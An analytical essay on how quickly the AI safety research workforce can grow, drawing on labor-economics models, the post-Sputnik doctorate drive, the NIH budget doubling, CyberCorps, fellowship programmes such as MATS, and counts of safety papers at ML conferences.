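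The act took years to have its full effect on the number of doctorates, according to the federal survey of new doctorates, which NCSES now runs. American universities awarded about 8,800 doctorates in all subjects in 1958 and about 29,500 in 1970. The total grew by 5% in 1959, 10% in 1962 and 14% in 1965, so growth took about four years after the act passed to reach double figures, and longer to peak. The number of science and engineering doctorates roughly tripled during the 1960s.

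By 1970 federal research spending had stopped keeping up with inflation, and universities had slowed their hiring. Physicists had an especially hard time finding work, and applicants far outnumbered jobs at their profession's placement meetings in the early 1970s. Students noticed, and by 1980 the number of new physics doctorates had fallen by more than a third.

It isn't clear that the country had been short of scientists. *How Real Is Our Shortage of Scientific Manpower?*, published in Air & Space Forces Magazine in the same month as the act (1958), noted that the country was in a recession, some engineers had lost their jobs, and demand for new engineering graduates had generally fallen. Kuehn and Salzman, who reviewed the research on the engineering labour market, report that economists who studied pay, employment and graduate numbers in this period found little sign of a classic shortage.

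### Why a shortage can last

In the textbook account of a labor shortage, employers who can't fill their posts offer more money, more people apply, some employers give up looking, and the vacancies disappear. Arrow and Capron (1959), in *Dynamic Shortages and Price Rises*, argued that engineers and scientists seemed to remain scarce for years because demand kept rising while pay was still catching up.

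Arrow (1958), in *Price-Quantity Adjustments in Multiple Markets with Rising Demands*, worked out the mathematics for many connected professions at once. For a single profession it reduces to one equation. Let X be the number of unfilled posts and let demand grow by e posts a year. Employers raise pay by an amount k each year for every unfilled post, and each unit of extra pay closes the gap by m posts. Then

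dX/dt = e − m·k·X

The shortage stops changing when the right-hand side is zero, at X = e/(m·k). Suppose demand grows by 100 posts a year, each $1,000 rise in pay reduces the shortage by 50 posts, and employers raise pay by $10 a year for each unfilled post. The shortage settles at 200 posts, and pay then rises by $2,000 a year, enough to offset the 100 posts that growth adds. If employers reacted twice as fast, the shortage would settle at 100 posts, but pay would still rise by $2,000 a year.

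The vacancies in this example last as long as demand keeps growing, even if universities are working perfectly well. Once demand levels off, the shortage halves about every 17 months. If a university had started training doctoral students for those 200 posts, most of the posts could be filled before any of the students graduated.

Arrow also showed that a shortage in one profession spreads to related ones. Higher pay in the first draws people out of the others, where pay then rises and posts go unfilled even if demand hasn't grown. If safety organisations hire many machine learning engineers, other employers of those engineers will have to pay more.

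The argument fits AI safety fairly well, because some employers have fixed headcounts or limited grants and can't raise pay quickly. In the equation, this means k is small and the shortage is large. But Arrow's model assumes people can enter a profession as soon as its pay rises, which isn't true of work that takes years to learn.

### Training for a market that changes

Freeman (1976), in *A cobweb model of the supply and starting salary of new engineers*, modelled the American market for engineers from 1948 to 1972, including the delay between choosing a subject and graduating. Students choose a subject based on what graduates earn today, but graduate into whatever market exists when they finish. 80,000 Hours' *Why are wages less stable in skilled professions?* describes how high pay attracts too many students, who push pay down when they graduate. Low pay then discourages the next students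 until engineers are scarce again. The model is named after the cobweb shape this cycle makes on a supply and demand graph.

In a small hypothetical profession, training takes six years. Starting pay is $150,000 minus $500 for each person who graduates that year, and one student enrols for every $1,000 of starting pay. With 100 graduates a year, pay is $100,000 and 100 new students enrol, so pay and enrolment stay steady. Then a funding boom adds $60,000 to what employers will pay.

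| | New graduates a year | Starting pay | Students who enrol each year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the boom | 100 | $100,000 | 100 |
| Years 0 to 5 | 100 | $160,000 | 160 |
| Years 6 to 11 | 160 | $130,000 | 130 |
| Years 12 to 17 | 130 | $145,000 | 145 |

The swings get smaller, and the market approaches 140 graduates a year with pay at $140,000. If each extra $1,000 of pay attracted more than two additional students, the swings would grow instead.

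Students who enrolled in year 0 expected to earn $160,000 and got $130,000, which is still more than before the boom. If the boom instead ends just as they graduate, 160 people compete for jobs when demand is back to its old level, pay drops to $70,000, and only 70 students enrol the following autumn.

Syverson later repeated Freeman's analysis, extended it to 1986, and found that the model tracked engineering enrolment accurately. But Ryoo and Rosen (2004), in *The Engineering Labor Market*, found that a model in which students look ahead also fits the data reasonably well. According to the National Research Council's *Forecasting Demand and Supply of Doctoral Scientists and Engineers* (2000), which describes an earlier version of this work, having many students already in training discourages others from enrolling, because they can see who they will be competing with. In the example, if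 students predicted the future correctly, 140 would enrol each year from the start and earn $140,000 when they graduated, and there would be no cycle.

Ryoo and Rosen studied a market in which most jobs need only a bachelor's degree. Participants at the National Research Council's workshop thought Ryoo and Rosen's model would suit doctorates less well, because the training is much longer and research grants create demand for graduate students that has little to do with demand for people with doctorates. Evidence from biomedicine supports this view. *Are Graduate Students Rational?* (Blume-Kohout and Clack, 2013) found that a 1% rise in biomedical scientists' current pay, relative to the alternatives, went with a rise of about 3.4% in new graduate students. Each extra government-funded place brought in about one extra student the same year. Funding places therefore fills them quickly, even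 when the job market six years later will be poor.

Ryoo and Rosen concluded that governments shouldn't subsidise technical training ahead of demand unless they know more about the future market than the people in it. Supporters of safety training would say they do know more, because they expect AI to become dangerous sooner than most students or universities are planning for. They can also argue that salaries are a bad guide to the value of safety research, because most of the benefit goes to people who don't pay for it. Freeman and Van Reenen regard such benefits, which economists call spillovers, as the strongest reason for governments to fund research.

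Still, graduates need jobs, however valuable their work would be. Butz, Bloom and colleagues (2003), in *Is There a Shortage of Scientists and Engineers?*, warned that adding scientists without also adding jobs at least ten years ahead would be destabilising. *Should the Government Subsidize Supply or Demand in the Market for Scientists* (2000) made nearly the opposite complaint, that American policymakers had paid companies to hire scientists without considering whether universities could train more of them. Both could be right, in which case a funder has to pay for university places and jobs together.

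### The doubling of the NIH budget

The National Institutes of Health (NIH) is the main funder of basic biological research in the United States. In 1998 members of Congress from both parties pressed to double the NIH budget over ten years, and the Clinton administration decided to do it in five. The budget rose from about $14 billion a year to $27 billion in 2003, an increase of 66% after allowing for the rising cost of research. Growth then nearly stopped, and by 2007 the budget bought about 11% less research than in 2004.

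Universities admitted more students almost at once. Hur, Ghaffarzadegan and Hawley (2015) report in *Effects of Government Spending on Research Workforce Development* that admissions to biomedical doctorates rose by 23% in five years. But those students needed five or six years to finish, and laboratories with new grants wanted trained people immediately, so they hired postdocs from abroad. Many of the additional postdocs during the doubling were born in other countries, and about half of the foreign-born ones had also earned their doctorates abroad.

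Immigration therefore supplied researchers while funding was growing, and American doctoral programmes supplied them later. According to Blume-Kohout and Clack, the extra doctoral students entered the job market just as funding stagnated. Since 2006, the number of new biomedical doctorates had generally exceeded the growth in related jobs. The National Academies describe a similar role for immigration in engineering, where more temporary visas after 1990 allowed the supply of engineers to adjust within about a year.

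The money may also have slowed some students down. Blume-Kohout and Clack found that when a larger share of graduate students had NIH support, a smaller share completed doctorates within six years. They give several reasons. Departments with more places may admit weaker applicants, who are more likely to drop out. Students near the end of their degrees have less reason to hurry if their funding will continue. Others may leave with a master's because jobs are easy to find.

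Young researchers did worst once the budget stopped growing. Among people who had never held a main NIH research grant, 20.5% of applications succeeded in 2003 but only 14.7% in 2006. The rate for experienced applicants also fell, from 35.1% to 23.6%. Researchers responded by applying more often, so they spent more time writing proposals and had less time to review other people's. By 2007, winning a new grant took about two proposals on average.

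Fewer young researchers could expect academic careers. The number of postdocs rose quickly during the doubling, while the number of people running their own laboratories barely changed. *Careers of an elite cohort of U.S. basic life science postdoctoral fellows* reports that the number of medical school faculty with PhDs did grow by 48% between 1993 and 2004, but then levelled off. Freeman and Van Reenen estimate that at most 20% to 30% of postdocs in the 2000s could expect academic research posts, compared with about three quarters who obtained academic jobs in the 1970s. *Shaping the Future of Research* reports that the share of life scientists in a tenure-track job five years after the doctorate fell from 17.3% in 1993 to 10.6% in 2010.

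*The writing on the wall* attributes the start of this decline to a much longer expansion before the doubling, from 1970 to 1998, when the NIH budget grew by about 9% a year. Institutions came to rely on growth, hiring more investigators on grant money and recruiting more trainees to do the work. Most of the graduates who left universities found other jobs. According to *From goal to outcome*, private companies absorbed much of the growth in the number of life scientists over fifty years, and some of those scientists worked in research. But students who had planned to run a university laboratory usually didn't get to.

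### What the extra money bought

It is hard to show that the doubling produced more science. Freeman and Van Reenen report that the number of biomedical papers from American laboratories kept growing steadily after 1999, with no jump. They also cite a study by Jacob and Lefgren that compared scientists who narrowly won an NIH grant between 1980 and 2000 with others who narrowly missed one. Winning increased their publications only slightly, though it helped younger scientists more. Many who missed out may have found other funding, so the comparison doesn't measure what would happen if the NIH closed.

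Hur and colleagues compared postdocs before and during the doubling. They found no significant overall change in papers or conference presentations, but postdocs stayed in these temporary jobs longer. American citizens stayed longer and published about as much as before, while foreigners with permanent residence published more without staying significantly longer.

Nobody knows how much biomedical research there would have been without the doubling, and counts of papers miss improvements in quality. Freeman and Van Reenen say the extra money may have led to more and better science, but they suspect the same increase spread over more years would have done more. They repeat this view in *Be Careful What You Wish For*, a shorter account in Issues in Science and Technology, but admit that it is difficult to test.

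Their reasoning is based on the number of researchers rather than the budget. Suppose a field has 1,000 researchers, 5% leave each year, and a government wants 1,500 within five years. Universities need to supply 50 new researchers a year before the drive, 150 to 170 a year during it, and 75 a year afterwards to replace the people who leave. They have to triple their output and then cut it by more than half, which hurts the people already in training when the cut comes.

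Rising pay may explain some of the disappointing return. Goolsbee (1998), in *Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?*, observed that most R&D spending goes on salaries and that the number of scientists changes little in the short run. When the government spends more, employers compete for the same people and pay rises. He found that federal spending raised scientists' pay significantly, particularly for physicists and aeronautical engineers, whose work is closely related to defence. He calculated that the usual estimates of what R&D policy achieves may be 30% to 50% too high. Private companies also have to pay the higher salaries, so they can afford less research of their own.

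ITIF's *Five Free Market Myths About Increasing Federal Research Funding* (2021) rejects the idea that public research displaces private research. ITIF, which argues for more federal funding, cites Cockburn and Henderson, who reviewed more than 60 articles and knew of no systematic quantitative study that had found public science to have a negative impact. It also cites a World Bank paper in which government funding significantly increased R&D investment. This evidence doesn't fully answer Goolsbee, because total spending can rise even if part of it only raises the pay of the same scientists. Measuring how much research a programme added requires counting researchers and their work as well as spending.

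### Scholarships tied to a job

CyberCorps is closer in size and purpose to what a safety programme might be. In the late 1990s American officials worried that the government had too few people able to defend its computers. The National Science Foundation, which funds university research, began awarding CyberCorps scholarships in 2001. Each pays tuition and a stipend for up to three years. In return, students must work in security for a government employer for as long as they held the scholarship, or repay the money. The scheme also helps universities improve their teaching of security.

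It started with about $11 million a year and was spending around $60 million a year by the early 2020s. It has supported several thousand students over more than two decades, or a few hundred a year at most. Most take bachelor's or master's degrees, and students can join partway through, so some graduate within one or two years instead of five or six. The great majority have gone on to government jobs, but it's unclear how many would have done so anyway, since a student who signs such a contract probably already finds government work attractive.

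Tying training to jobs works only while the employer is hiring. After President Trump froze most federal civilian hiring in January 2025, some CyberCorps graduates struggled to find jobs that would satisfy their contracts and risked having to repay their scholarships. Many private companies need people with their training, but the contracts depended on federal hiring.

An AI safety version of CyberCorps could depend less on one employer by requiring graduates to spend two years at any approved company, university, nonprofit or government institute. But the same few funders support many of the nonprofits, so their vacancies could still disappear together. CyberCorps also mostly trains people for established jobs, so it is less useful as a model for training research leads, who need longer training and more of a senior researcher's time.

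### How far the comparison holds

AI safety is a far smaller field than biomedicine. Blume-Kohout and Clack's data show about 280,000 people in biomedical science jobs in an average year between 1999 and 2010, and about 20,000 new graduate students a year. A 23% rise in that intake is more than 4,000 people, several times as many as the technical safety field employs. The safety field could therefore multiply in size without universities expanding, if a small share of computing and mathematics students chose it over another topic.

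Goolsbee's objection is also weaker for AI safety because the field is small. When the government hires half the country's physicists, extra money mostly raises physicists' pay. A small field can draw people from much larger ones by raising its pay slightly, as Arrow's model of connected professions implies. The objection still applies to experienced safety researchers, because there are few of them and nobody can train more of them quickly. Higher salaries may only move them from one safety organisation to another, so for the field to grow this way, researchers have to come from other subjects.

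The older cases are least encouraging about speed. Neither the drive after Sputnik nor an extra $13 billion a year for medical research made doctorates much shorter. In both cases, the first large increase in graduates took about as long as a degree, so a safety drive that begins in 2027 should produce its first extra doctorates in the early 2030s. Some help would come earlier, because funded students start working in research groups soon after they enrol.

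A deadline also weakens the case for growing slowly. If disruption rises with the square of the number of laboratories that open in a year, opening 100 at once causes 10,000 units of disruption, while opening 20 a year for five years causes only 2,000. But if laboratories open at the start of the year, the 100 will have done 500 laboratory-years of work after five years, and the gradual approach only 300. Somebody who expects the deadline at the end of those five years might reasonably accept the extra disruption, whereas Freeman and Van Reenen were thinking about medical research that would still be useful decades later.

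The rush would be much harder on the students if the deadline turned out to be distant and funders lost interest. The students would have better prospects than the physicists of 1970, because the AI industry employs many people with similar skills. But some of the jobs would be in capabilities research, so a safety drive that lost its funding could speed up AI development.

Funders can reduce this risk before the first student enrols. Freeman and Van Reenen suggest that each research grant include extra money for the university to hold in reserve, to support researchers when spending levels off. A safety funder could similarly set aside two years of salary for each doctoral student at the start. The same budget would then pay for fewer students, but those who finished in 2032 would have time to look for permanent posts even if the funder had stopped making new grants by then.

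## How fast short programmes bring people in

AI safety fellowships are mentored research programmes that last weeks or months and usually don't lead to a degree. They are the main alternative to a doctorate for anyone who expects an early deadline. Someone who applied to MATS, the best known of these fellowships, by the closing date of 6 September 2026 could finish a first research project on 10 April 2027, seven months later. A student who applies for a doctorate in December 2026 is unlikely to have results before the middle of 2028.

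### What a fellow does

MATS first asks applicants for their background, short essays and two references, and gives them a 20-minute reasoning test. Those who want to do experiments then take tests of research taste and programming, and the programming test takes three to five hours. Applicants who pass choose particular mentors, who may interview them or set more tasks. One applicant, in *2026 Winter AI Safety Fellowship Application Experiences Results* (2025), reported spending 22 hours on an earlier version of this process, 13 of them on questions from individual mentors.

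MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?* shows 2,203 applications and 126 offers for Summer 2026, an offer rate of 5.7%. North American computing departments make about one doctoral offer for every eight applications, so by this crude measure MATS is roughly twice as selective.

It isn't clear that MATS picks the right people. MATS (2026) compared applications with the ratings that mentors later gave to fellows. Scores on a standard programming test predicted who got in, but not how well they then did. The whole application explained 8%, 34% and 26% of the variation in mentors' ratings in three successive cohorts. These figures cover only the people MATS admitted, so the test may still separate good programmers from bad ones among all applicants. But mentors probably turn away many people who would have done as well as those they accept.

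The comparison also casts doubt on Ryan Kidd's claim that mentors' ratings have improved as MATS has grown. The average rating stayed between 7.2 and 7.5 out of 10 over the four cohorts before Summer 2026. Kidd may have had earlier cohorts in mind, or mentors may have raised their standards.

MATS's *Summer 2026* describes the organisation's largest programme so far, with 120 fellows and 100 mentors, mostly in Berkeley and London. MATS offered each fellow $15,000 for twelve weeks, plus housing, meals, travel and $12,000 of computing. Each fellow settles on a research question with a mentor in the first weeks. Some mentors assign one, while others let fellows choose from a list or propose their own. The fellow and mentor then meet for at least an hour a week. A research manager checks in regularly and helps when a project stalls. Fellows usually write a research plan midway and present their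 results at a symposium at the end.

MATS reports that about three quarters of fellows then continue into a funded extension of 6 to 12 months. It chooses them based on their mentor's endorsement and a blind review of their work so far, and expects them to work much more independently during the extension. Most fellows therefore train for 9 to 15 months in total, still far less time than a doctorate takes.

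Research managers also help fellows apply for jobs and grants. In a 2025 survey of MATS alumni, 32 said the programme had improved their research skills, 30 said it had strengthened their CV, 24 said it had given them professional contacts and 21 said it had led to a reference from their mentor. Alumni who did well were probably more likely to reply. Still, the contacts and references are useful because safety employers rely heavily on recommendations from people they know.

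A mentor can guide many more fellows than a professor can guide doctoral students. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, has worked with about 60 fellows. At twelve weeks each, not counting extensions, they received about 14 years of training in total, which is less time than three American computing doctorates take.

MATS has had no trouble finding people willing to mentor. For its Winter 2024–25 programme, 87 prospective mentors asked for a total of 223 fellows, but MATS expected to accept only 80. This supports the view that money limits how many beginners a programme can take, although MATS also selects mentors based on experts' opinions of their research.

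### Courses, part-time schemes and company fellowships

BlueDot Impact's courses introduce beginners to the arguments and the main lines of research, and beginners often take one before they apply for a fellowship. 80,000 Hours counts nearly 1,000 former students working full time in AI safety, but Stephen McAleese counted only 1,100 full-time equivalents in the whole field. BlueDot can't have taught nearly everyone in the field, so either 80,000 Hours counts safety jobs much more loosely than McAleese does, or the field is much bigger than he thought.

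SPAR is a remote programme in which people do part-time research with a mentor. It suits students because they can take part without leaving their degrees. It accepts about 18% of applicants, according to the applicant who spent 22 hours on MATS. A commenter on *How to properly reject AI safety fellowship applicants* distinguished part-time unpaid programmes like SPAR from full-time paid fellowships and, above those, a few elite ones.

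AI companies now run their own fellowships. OpenAI (2026) announced one in April, with applications due by 3 May and decisions by 25 July. Fellows work with OpenAI mentors and must produce something substantial by the end, such as a paper, a benchmark or a dataset. They get computing support but no access to the company's internal systems, so, like academics, they have difficulty studying models that OpenAI hasn't released.

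Anthropic's four-month fellowship has had more than 200 fellows since early 2025, who choose among projects proposed by the company's researchers. More than 35% of fellows from past cohorts went on to safety jobs at Anthropic, so the fellowship also serves as a way to assess job candidates. If 150 fellows have finished, over 50 have taken such jobs, which is a large number compared with the 119 safety staff that Glass.ai counted at the company.

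Anthropic's results have declined as the programme has grown. An earlier call for applicants, *Anthropic Fellows Program for AI safety research*, reported that over 80% of the first cohort had produced papers and over 40% had joined the company. By the newer count, just over 65% of all fellows have published work, though recent fellows have had less time to do so.

| Programme | Length | Pay | Numbers |
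|---|---|---|---|
| SPAR | part time, remote | none | about 18% of applicants accepted |
| MATS, Summer 2026 | 12 weeks | $15,000, with housing and meals | 126 offers from 2,203 applications |
| Anthropic, mid-2026 | 4 months | $3,850 a week | over 200 fellows since early 2025 |
| OpenAI, 14 September 2026 to 5 February 2027 | nearly 5 months | monthly stipend, amount not in the announcement | not in the announcement |

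### More fellows than posts

The April 2026 review of hiring in the field projected that 2,000 to 2,500 people would finish fellowships during the year, and found that many programmes accept fewer than 3% of applicants. Pivotal, a research fellowship with 129 alumni, reports an acceptance rate of about 3%.

Low acceptance rates exaggerate how hard it is to get into at least one programme. Suppose 1,000 people each apply to the same five programmes, and each programme has 40 places. Each programme accepts 4% of its applicants, but together they have places for 20% of the people. Many people also try again. According to MATS's *Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?*, about 26% of the Summer 2026 applicants had applied in an earlier round.

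Many of these programmes leave places empty, though they could probably admit more people without much loss of quality. Applications predicted mentors' ratings poorly at MATS, and even good selection methods predict later performance only moderately well. Some programmes also get thousands of applications per cohort and can spend only a few minutes on each. Their staff may still be right that the remaining applicants aren't good enough.

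The case for short programmes depends on what happens to fellows afterwards. McAleese counted 1,100 people working in the field, and about twice that many fellows are expected in 2026. Suppose the field grows by 26% in a year, the top of the range for recent growth, and another 10% of its people leave and need replacing (a guess). That makes about 400 openings, or one for every five or six fellows. If the field is twice as big as McAleese's count, there is one opening for every two or three. Fellows also have to compete for these openings with earlier fellows and with experienced people from other fields.

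Some of the 2,000 to 2,500 don't need a job yet, because they are going back to a degree or continuing on a grant. Others will appear twice in the total. Clay, in *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?*, looked up 647 current and former participants in nine fellowships and found that 11% had done another fellowship afterwards, which he thought was inefficient. One reader replied that some people need six months to change careers where others need three. That is reasonable as long as the second fellowship teaches them something new, but if they take it because nobody will hire them, it hides the shortage of jobs.

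Fellowships have therefore moved the bottleneck to finding jobs for their graduates. According to the review, new programmes would still be valuable if they trained more senior people or filled particular gaps, such as computer security. Another programme for beginners would mostly increase competition for the same few hundred posts, unless funders also paid for more posts and found supervisors for the new staff.

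### How many fellows stay in the field

MATS said in early 2026 that about 80% of its alumni worked in AI safety or security. The April review gives the same figure for those who took part before 2025. By November, MATS's figure was 75% for those who took part before 2026. If a third of this larger group took part in 2025, and the earlier alumni are still at 80%, only about 65% of the 2025 fellows work in the field. Some 2025 fellows may still be finishing degrees, and some earlier alumni may have left the field. But the decline would also fit with fellows starting to outnumber jobs.

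Clay also got about 80% across the nine fellowships, but he warned readers to treat the figure as a rough indication. He had no formal definition of working in AI safety and decided case by case, partly with AI tools. His sample included only people who listed the fellowship on LinkedIn, which those who have left the field have less reason to do. Some were still fellows, and a third of the profiles came from MATS. In reply to a reader, he estimated that about 4.5% worked at the leading AI companies outside the safety teams, where some may be doing capabilities research.

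Other fellowships probably keep fewer of their fellows in the field than MATS does. Employers know MATS better, its mentors often work at the organisations that hire, and most of its fellows get an extension that brings them closer to a job. A short remote programme offers much less of this.

The number of fellows in 2026 is another reason to doubt that 80% will keep staying in the field. If 80% of that year's 2,000 to 2,500 fellows stayed, the field would gain 1,600 to 2,000 people and more than double in a year. It has grown by about a quarter a year at most, according to McAleese's counts.

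### How many would have come anyway

A high retention rate doesn't show that a fellowship brought anyone into the field, because the fellows who stay might have entered it anyway. For example, a programme that admits only people already set on a safety career might retain 90 of its 100 fellows. If 80 of those 90 would have entered the field without it, the programme adds 10 people. A programme that admits people who are merely curious might retain only 50 of 100, but if 10 of those would have entered anyway, it adds 40. A funder who looked only at retention would choose the first programme, even though the second adds more people.

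Nobody has good figures for this. Clay calls it the most valuable question his data might help answer, and asked readers how to go about it. MATS could start by comparing its fellows with the 63 people on its Summer 2026 waiting list, whom mentors had also judged worth taking. If 80% of the fellows and 60% of those who never got a place were working in safety two years later, the gap would be unlikely to be due to chance. With so few people, a gap of 10 percentage points could well be. Those who missed out may also have joined another fellowship, so the comparison would show the effect of MATS relative to the alternatives, rather than the total effect of fellowships.

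The best available substitute is to ask people what influenced them. Coefficient Giving, the funder formerly called Open Philanthropy, did this in 2020 and 2023. Asya Bergal, who works on its grants to bring people into the field, reports the results in *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* (2026). In 2023 her team asked 329 people who worked on global catastrophic risks, or seemed likely to, to name the four most important influences on their careers.

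| Influence | Share who named it in their top four |
|---|---|
| A university group | 25% |
| 80,000 Hours | 20% |
| Effective altruism conferences | 12% |
| Eliezer Yudkowsky's writing | 11% |
| MATS | 2% |
| An online introductory course on AI safety | 2% |

In all, 60% of respondents named at least one programme or organisation that Bergal's team was funding. They answered without a list to choose from, so the question didn't directly prompt them to name university groups. But they knew who was asking, which may have made them think of things the funder had paid for. Her team also found some respondents through the organisations whose influence it wanted to measure. Bergal acknowledges both problems and warns that the answers mostly describe 2020 to 2022. MATS only started in late 2021, so its 2% is very weak evidence about fellowships today.

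The survey also left out people who joined a university group and then did something else, so a group of 50 that produced one researcher would look as good as a group of two that produced one. The survey is decent evidence that student groups often play a part when people enter the field, but weak evidence about what an additional group would achieve.

Student groups for AI safety or effective altruism hold reading groups and retreats, and introduce members to people already working in the field. Gabriel Wu arrived at Harvard before it had a formal safety group and joined seven to ten students who met weekly in a dining hall. He went on to a workshop, a research bootcamp and an internship, and now works on alignment at OpenAI. He credits older students who kept pressing him to apply for things. Adam Kaufman joined the Harvard group's reading course, met the head of the safety nonprofit Redwood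 Research at one of its retreats, and then did MATS with Redwood, where he now works. Bergal says she chose these cases partly to make her point.

A programme helps some people start sooner in a career they would have had anyway. Julian Hazell, a former grantmaker at Coefficient Giving, thinks that he would probably have entered AI governance without his fellowship and career grant, but that they made him useful much sooner. If the deadline is three years away, helping someone start a year earlier adds a third as much working time as bringing in someone who would never have joined the field.

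### Whether useful work follows within a year

Bergal argues that many of the people large safety organisations are now hiring would do more good by starting or joining programmes that bring others into the field. Her team gave more than $150 million to such work in 2025, so she has a stake in the argument, but she also knows the results unusually well. Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood, agreed that anyone able to do this should strongly consider it, but didn't know how many of those hires were able to. Many fellows already compete for each post, so her argument is strongest for programmes that train experienced people. If a researcher who could supervise others leaves to run a course for beginners, the shortage of supervisors gets worse, because there are fewer of them and more people who need one.

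When a reader asked Bergal whether short timelines weakened her case, she replied that they did for work with school pupils. Otherwise, she had often seen people do useful work within a year of getting involved, even some university students. This is one grantmaker's impression, and she gave no figures for how often it happens or how useful the work was. But it fits the MATS calendar, in which an applicant can finish a project in seven months.

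A year is realistic only for people who already have most of the skills. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, for example, got a copy of a book on superintelligence in his first week at university in 2015. He earned a bachelor's in computer science and a master's in machine learning and started a doctorate, all before or alongside his first safety research in 2022. He paused the doctorate, did MATS in early 2023 and then founded Apollo. He says Apollo would definitely not exist without MATS, but the programme took up only a few months of about eight years.

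### What fellows bring from university

Most MATS fellows haven't finished a doctorate. MATS reported that 10% of the 63 people in its Winter 2023–24 programme had a doctorate and 17% had a master's as their highest degree. Another 48% were still studying for a bachelor's, a master's or a doctorate. MATS doesn't separate the doctoral students from the other students, so the share who held or were taking a doctorate could be from 10% to 58%.

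Later figures cover applicants, who may differ from the people MATS accepts. MATS's *How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?* reports that 20% to 28% of applicants in the four cohorts before Summer 2026 were at doctoral level, and only 2% had never been to college. The last of those cohorts drew 1,296 applications, so about 360 came from people at doctoral level. Fellowships can therefore draw on several times as many people with research training as the 30 to 80 who might complete safety doctorates each year at universities in Britain, the United States and Canada.

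A fellowship can replace the doctorate for some people, but rarely the education that comes before it. In twelve weeks, somebody who can already program and knows some machine learning can learn to run a safety experiment under guidance, but that is too short to teach those subjects from the beginning. It is also much less than the five years Adam Gleave thinks a research lead needs, although an extension and a few years in a good team could make up some of the difference.

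People also move from fellowships back to universities. Some of Pivotal's alumni have started doctorates at Oxford, Stanford and elsewhere. The Cooperative AI Foundation supports fellows during their doctorates, and chose 14 from 240 applications, according to *Announcing the 2026 Cooperative AI PhD Fellows*. Students on this route get both a university supervisor and contact with the safety field. Other fellows leave their degrees, as Kaufman and Hobbhahn did when their research went well.

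Short programmes can grow quickly because they take people whom universities have already trained. MATS grew from 80 places in Winter 2024–25 to 120 in Summer 2026, and has since moved to three programmes a year. It could expand without waiting for anyone to finish a new degree, because almost everyone who could become a fellow before 2030 is already at university or has left it.

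## How many trained researchers turn to safety work

Universities can supply safety researchers fastest if people they have already trained switch to safety work. A machine learning professor can take up a safety problem this term without another degree, and can bring students into the work. ETO found that safety was still a tiny part of AI research in 2023, but its share has grown a great deal since then.

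### Safety papers at the main conferences

In 2026, researchers classified all 55,794 papers that the three leading machine learning conferences, ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, had accepted since 2019. They used a language model to sort the papers by title and abstract into four classes: AI safety; truthfulness, reliability and explainability; ethics and fairness; or general capabilities. The model then assigned each safety paper to one of 17 topics and scored how central safety was to the work.

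| Year | Classed as safety | All papers accepted | Safety as a share of all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 9 | 2,701 | 0.3% |
| 2020 | 26 | 3,669 | 0.7% |
| 2021 | 31 | 4,674 | 0.7% |
| 2022 | 48 | 4,998 | 1.0% |
| 2023 | 101 | 6,619 | 1.5% |
| 2024 | 370 | 8,905 | 4.2% |
| 2025 | 744 | 12,249 | 6.1% |
| 2026, without NeurIPS | 999 | 11,979 | 8.3% |

The conferences grew more than fourfold, but this explains only a small part of the rise. If safety papers had kept their 2019 share, the conferences would have accepted about 40 of them in 2026 instead of 999. The final 2026 count will be higher because NeurIPS comes at the end of the year.

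The group also searched the papers' full text for connections to a list of safety organisations, fellowships and funders. A language model checked whether each match was an author's affiliation, an acknowledgment or a passing mention. In 2019, five of the nine safety papers had a connection. In 2026, 150 of the 954 papers whose text the group could retrieve had one, or 16%. The dedicated safety field published more papers every year, but most of the growth came from researchers with no visible connection to it.

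That leaves 804 papers from outside the field. If each took its main author six months to a year, together they took 400 to 800 person-years, not counting the co-authors' time. Stephen McAleese counted about 600 full-time equivalents in technical safety organisations in 2025. Researchers from outside the field, whom he mostly left out, may therefore be doing about as much safety research as the people he counted.

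### How much of the growth is real

This estimate depends on which papers the language model classified as safety work, a broad category that includes narrow technical problems with little bearing on catastrophic risk. The group considered scoring papers for their relevance to such risks, but found that language models did this poorly and noted that people can also disagree about a paper's relevance.

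Random labelling errors can't explain the trend. The model labelled only nine of 2,701 papers as safety in 2019, so it wrongly labelled at most about one paper in 300. At that rate, about 40 of the 999 papers it labelled as safety in 2026 would be mistakes. The error rate may have risen, however, because far more papers now fall near the boundary between safety and ordinary work on reliability.

The list of organisations is also incomplete. The group estimates that it missed about 10% of affiliations with the organisations on its list, which would raise the number of linked papers from 150 to about 167. It could not find links to organisations missing from the list, or trace researchers who moved into safety after taking a course or talking to a colleague. The field's own recruiting may therefore have indirectly produced some of the growth from outside.

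Relabelling is harder to rule out. The model classified papers using only their titles and abstracts, so a researcher could move into the safety class by describing the same work differently. Someone who studied how to fool image classifiers in 2019 might now use similar mathematics to study how to get a chatbot to break its rules. The largest jump in the share, from 1.5% to 4.2%, came in 2024, when much of machine learning had recently turned to language models. Some researchers may have switched to language models along with the rest of the field and ended up in the safety class without deciding to work on safety.

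If old methods now help to stop capable models from misbehaving, the field has gained useful research, whatever the researcher's motives. But a project relabelled as safety work adds nothing if it would have gone ahead in the same form anyway. Even if that is true of half of the 804 papers, the other 400 or so are nearly twice the number of safety papers the three conferences accepted from 2019 to 2023.

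The data are public, so somebody could check this more directly. For each outside paper from 2026, they could look up what its first author had published three years earlier and have specialists compare the methods and questions without seeing the titles. That would show how many researchers had changed their work rather than only the words they use to describe it.

### What it costs to change subject

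Funders can offer grants to draw more researchers into safety work, but scientists don't readily change direction for money. In *The Elasticity of Science*, Myers (2020) studied competitions in which the NIH, the American medical research funder, set aside about $2–3 million for proposals on a narrow topic, such as treatments for opioid abuse.

Myers measured how closely each scientist's earlier publications resembled a grant's topic, then estimated how similarity and money affected the decision to apply. If a scientist will apply for a more distant topic only when it comes with more money, the extra money is what it takes to make the change worthwhile. Larger grants also attract more rivals, which lowers each applicant's chance of winning. Ignoring this would make scientists look less interested in money than they are, so Myers included the expected number of rivals in the model.

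In a blog post about this research, *Scientist led or mission oriented* (2019), Myers estimated that a scientist would expect about $4 million to change direction by 30%, more than any of the NIH's common grants provide. An early abstract, reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018), estimated that a smaller change would take an extra $1 million a year, four times the usual funding. Myers's teaching slides, *The Economics of Science* (2023), give an elasticity of about 0.1, meaning 10% more expected funding changes the similarity of a scientist's topic by about 1%.

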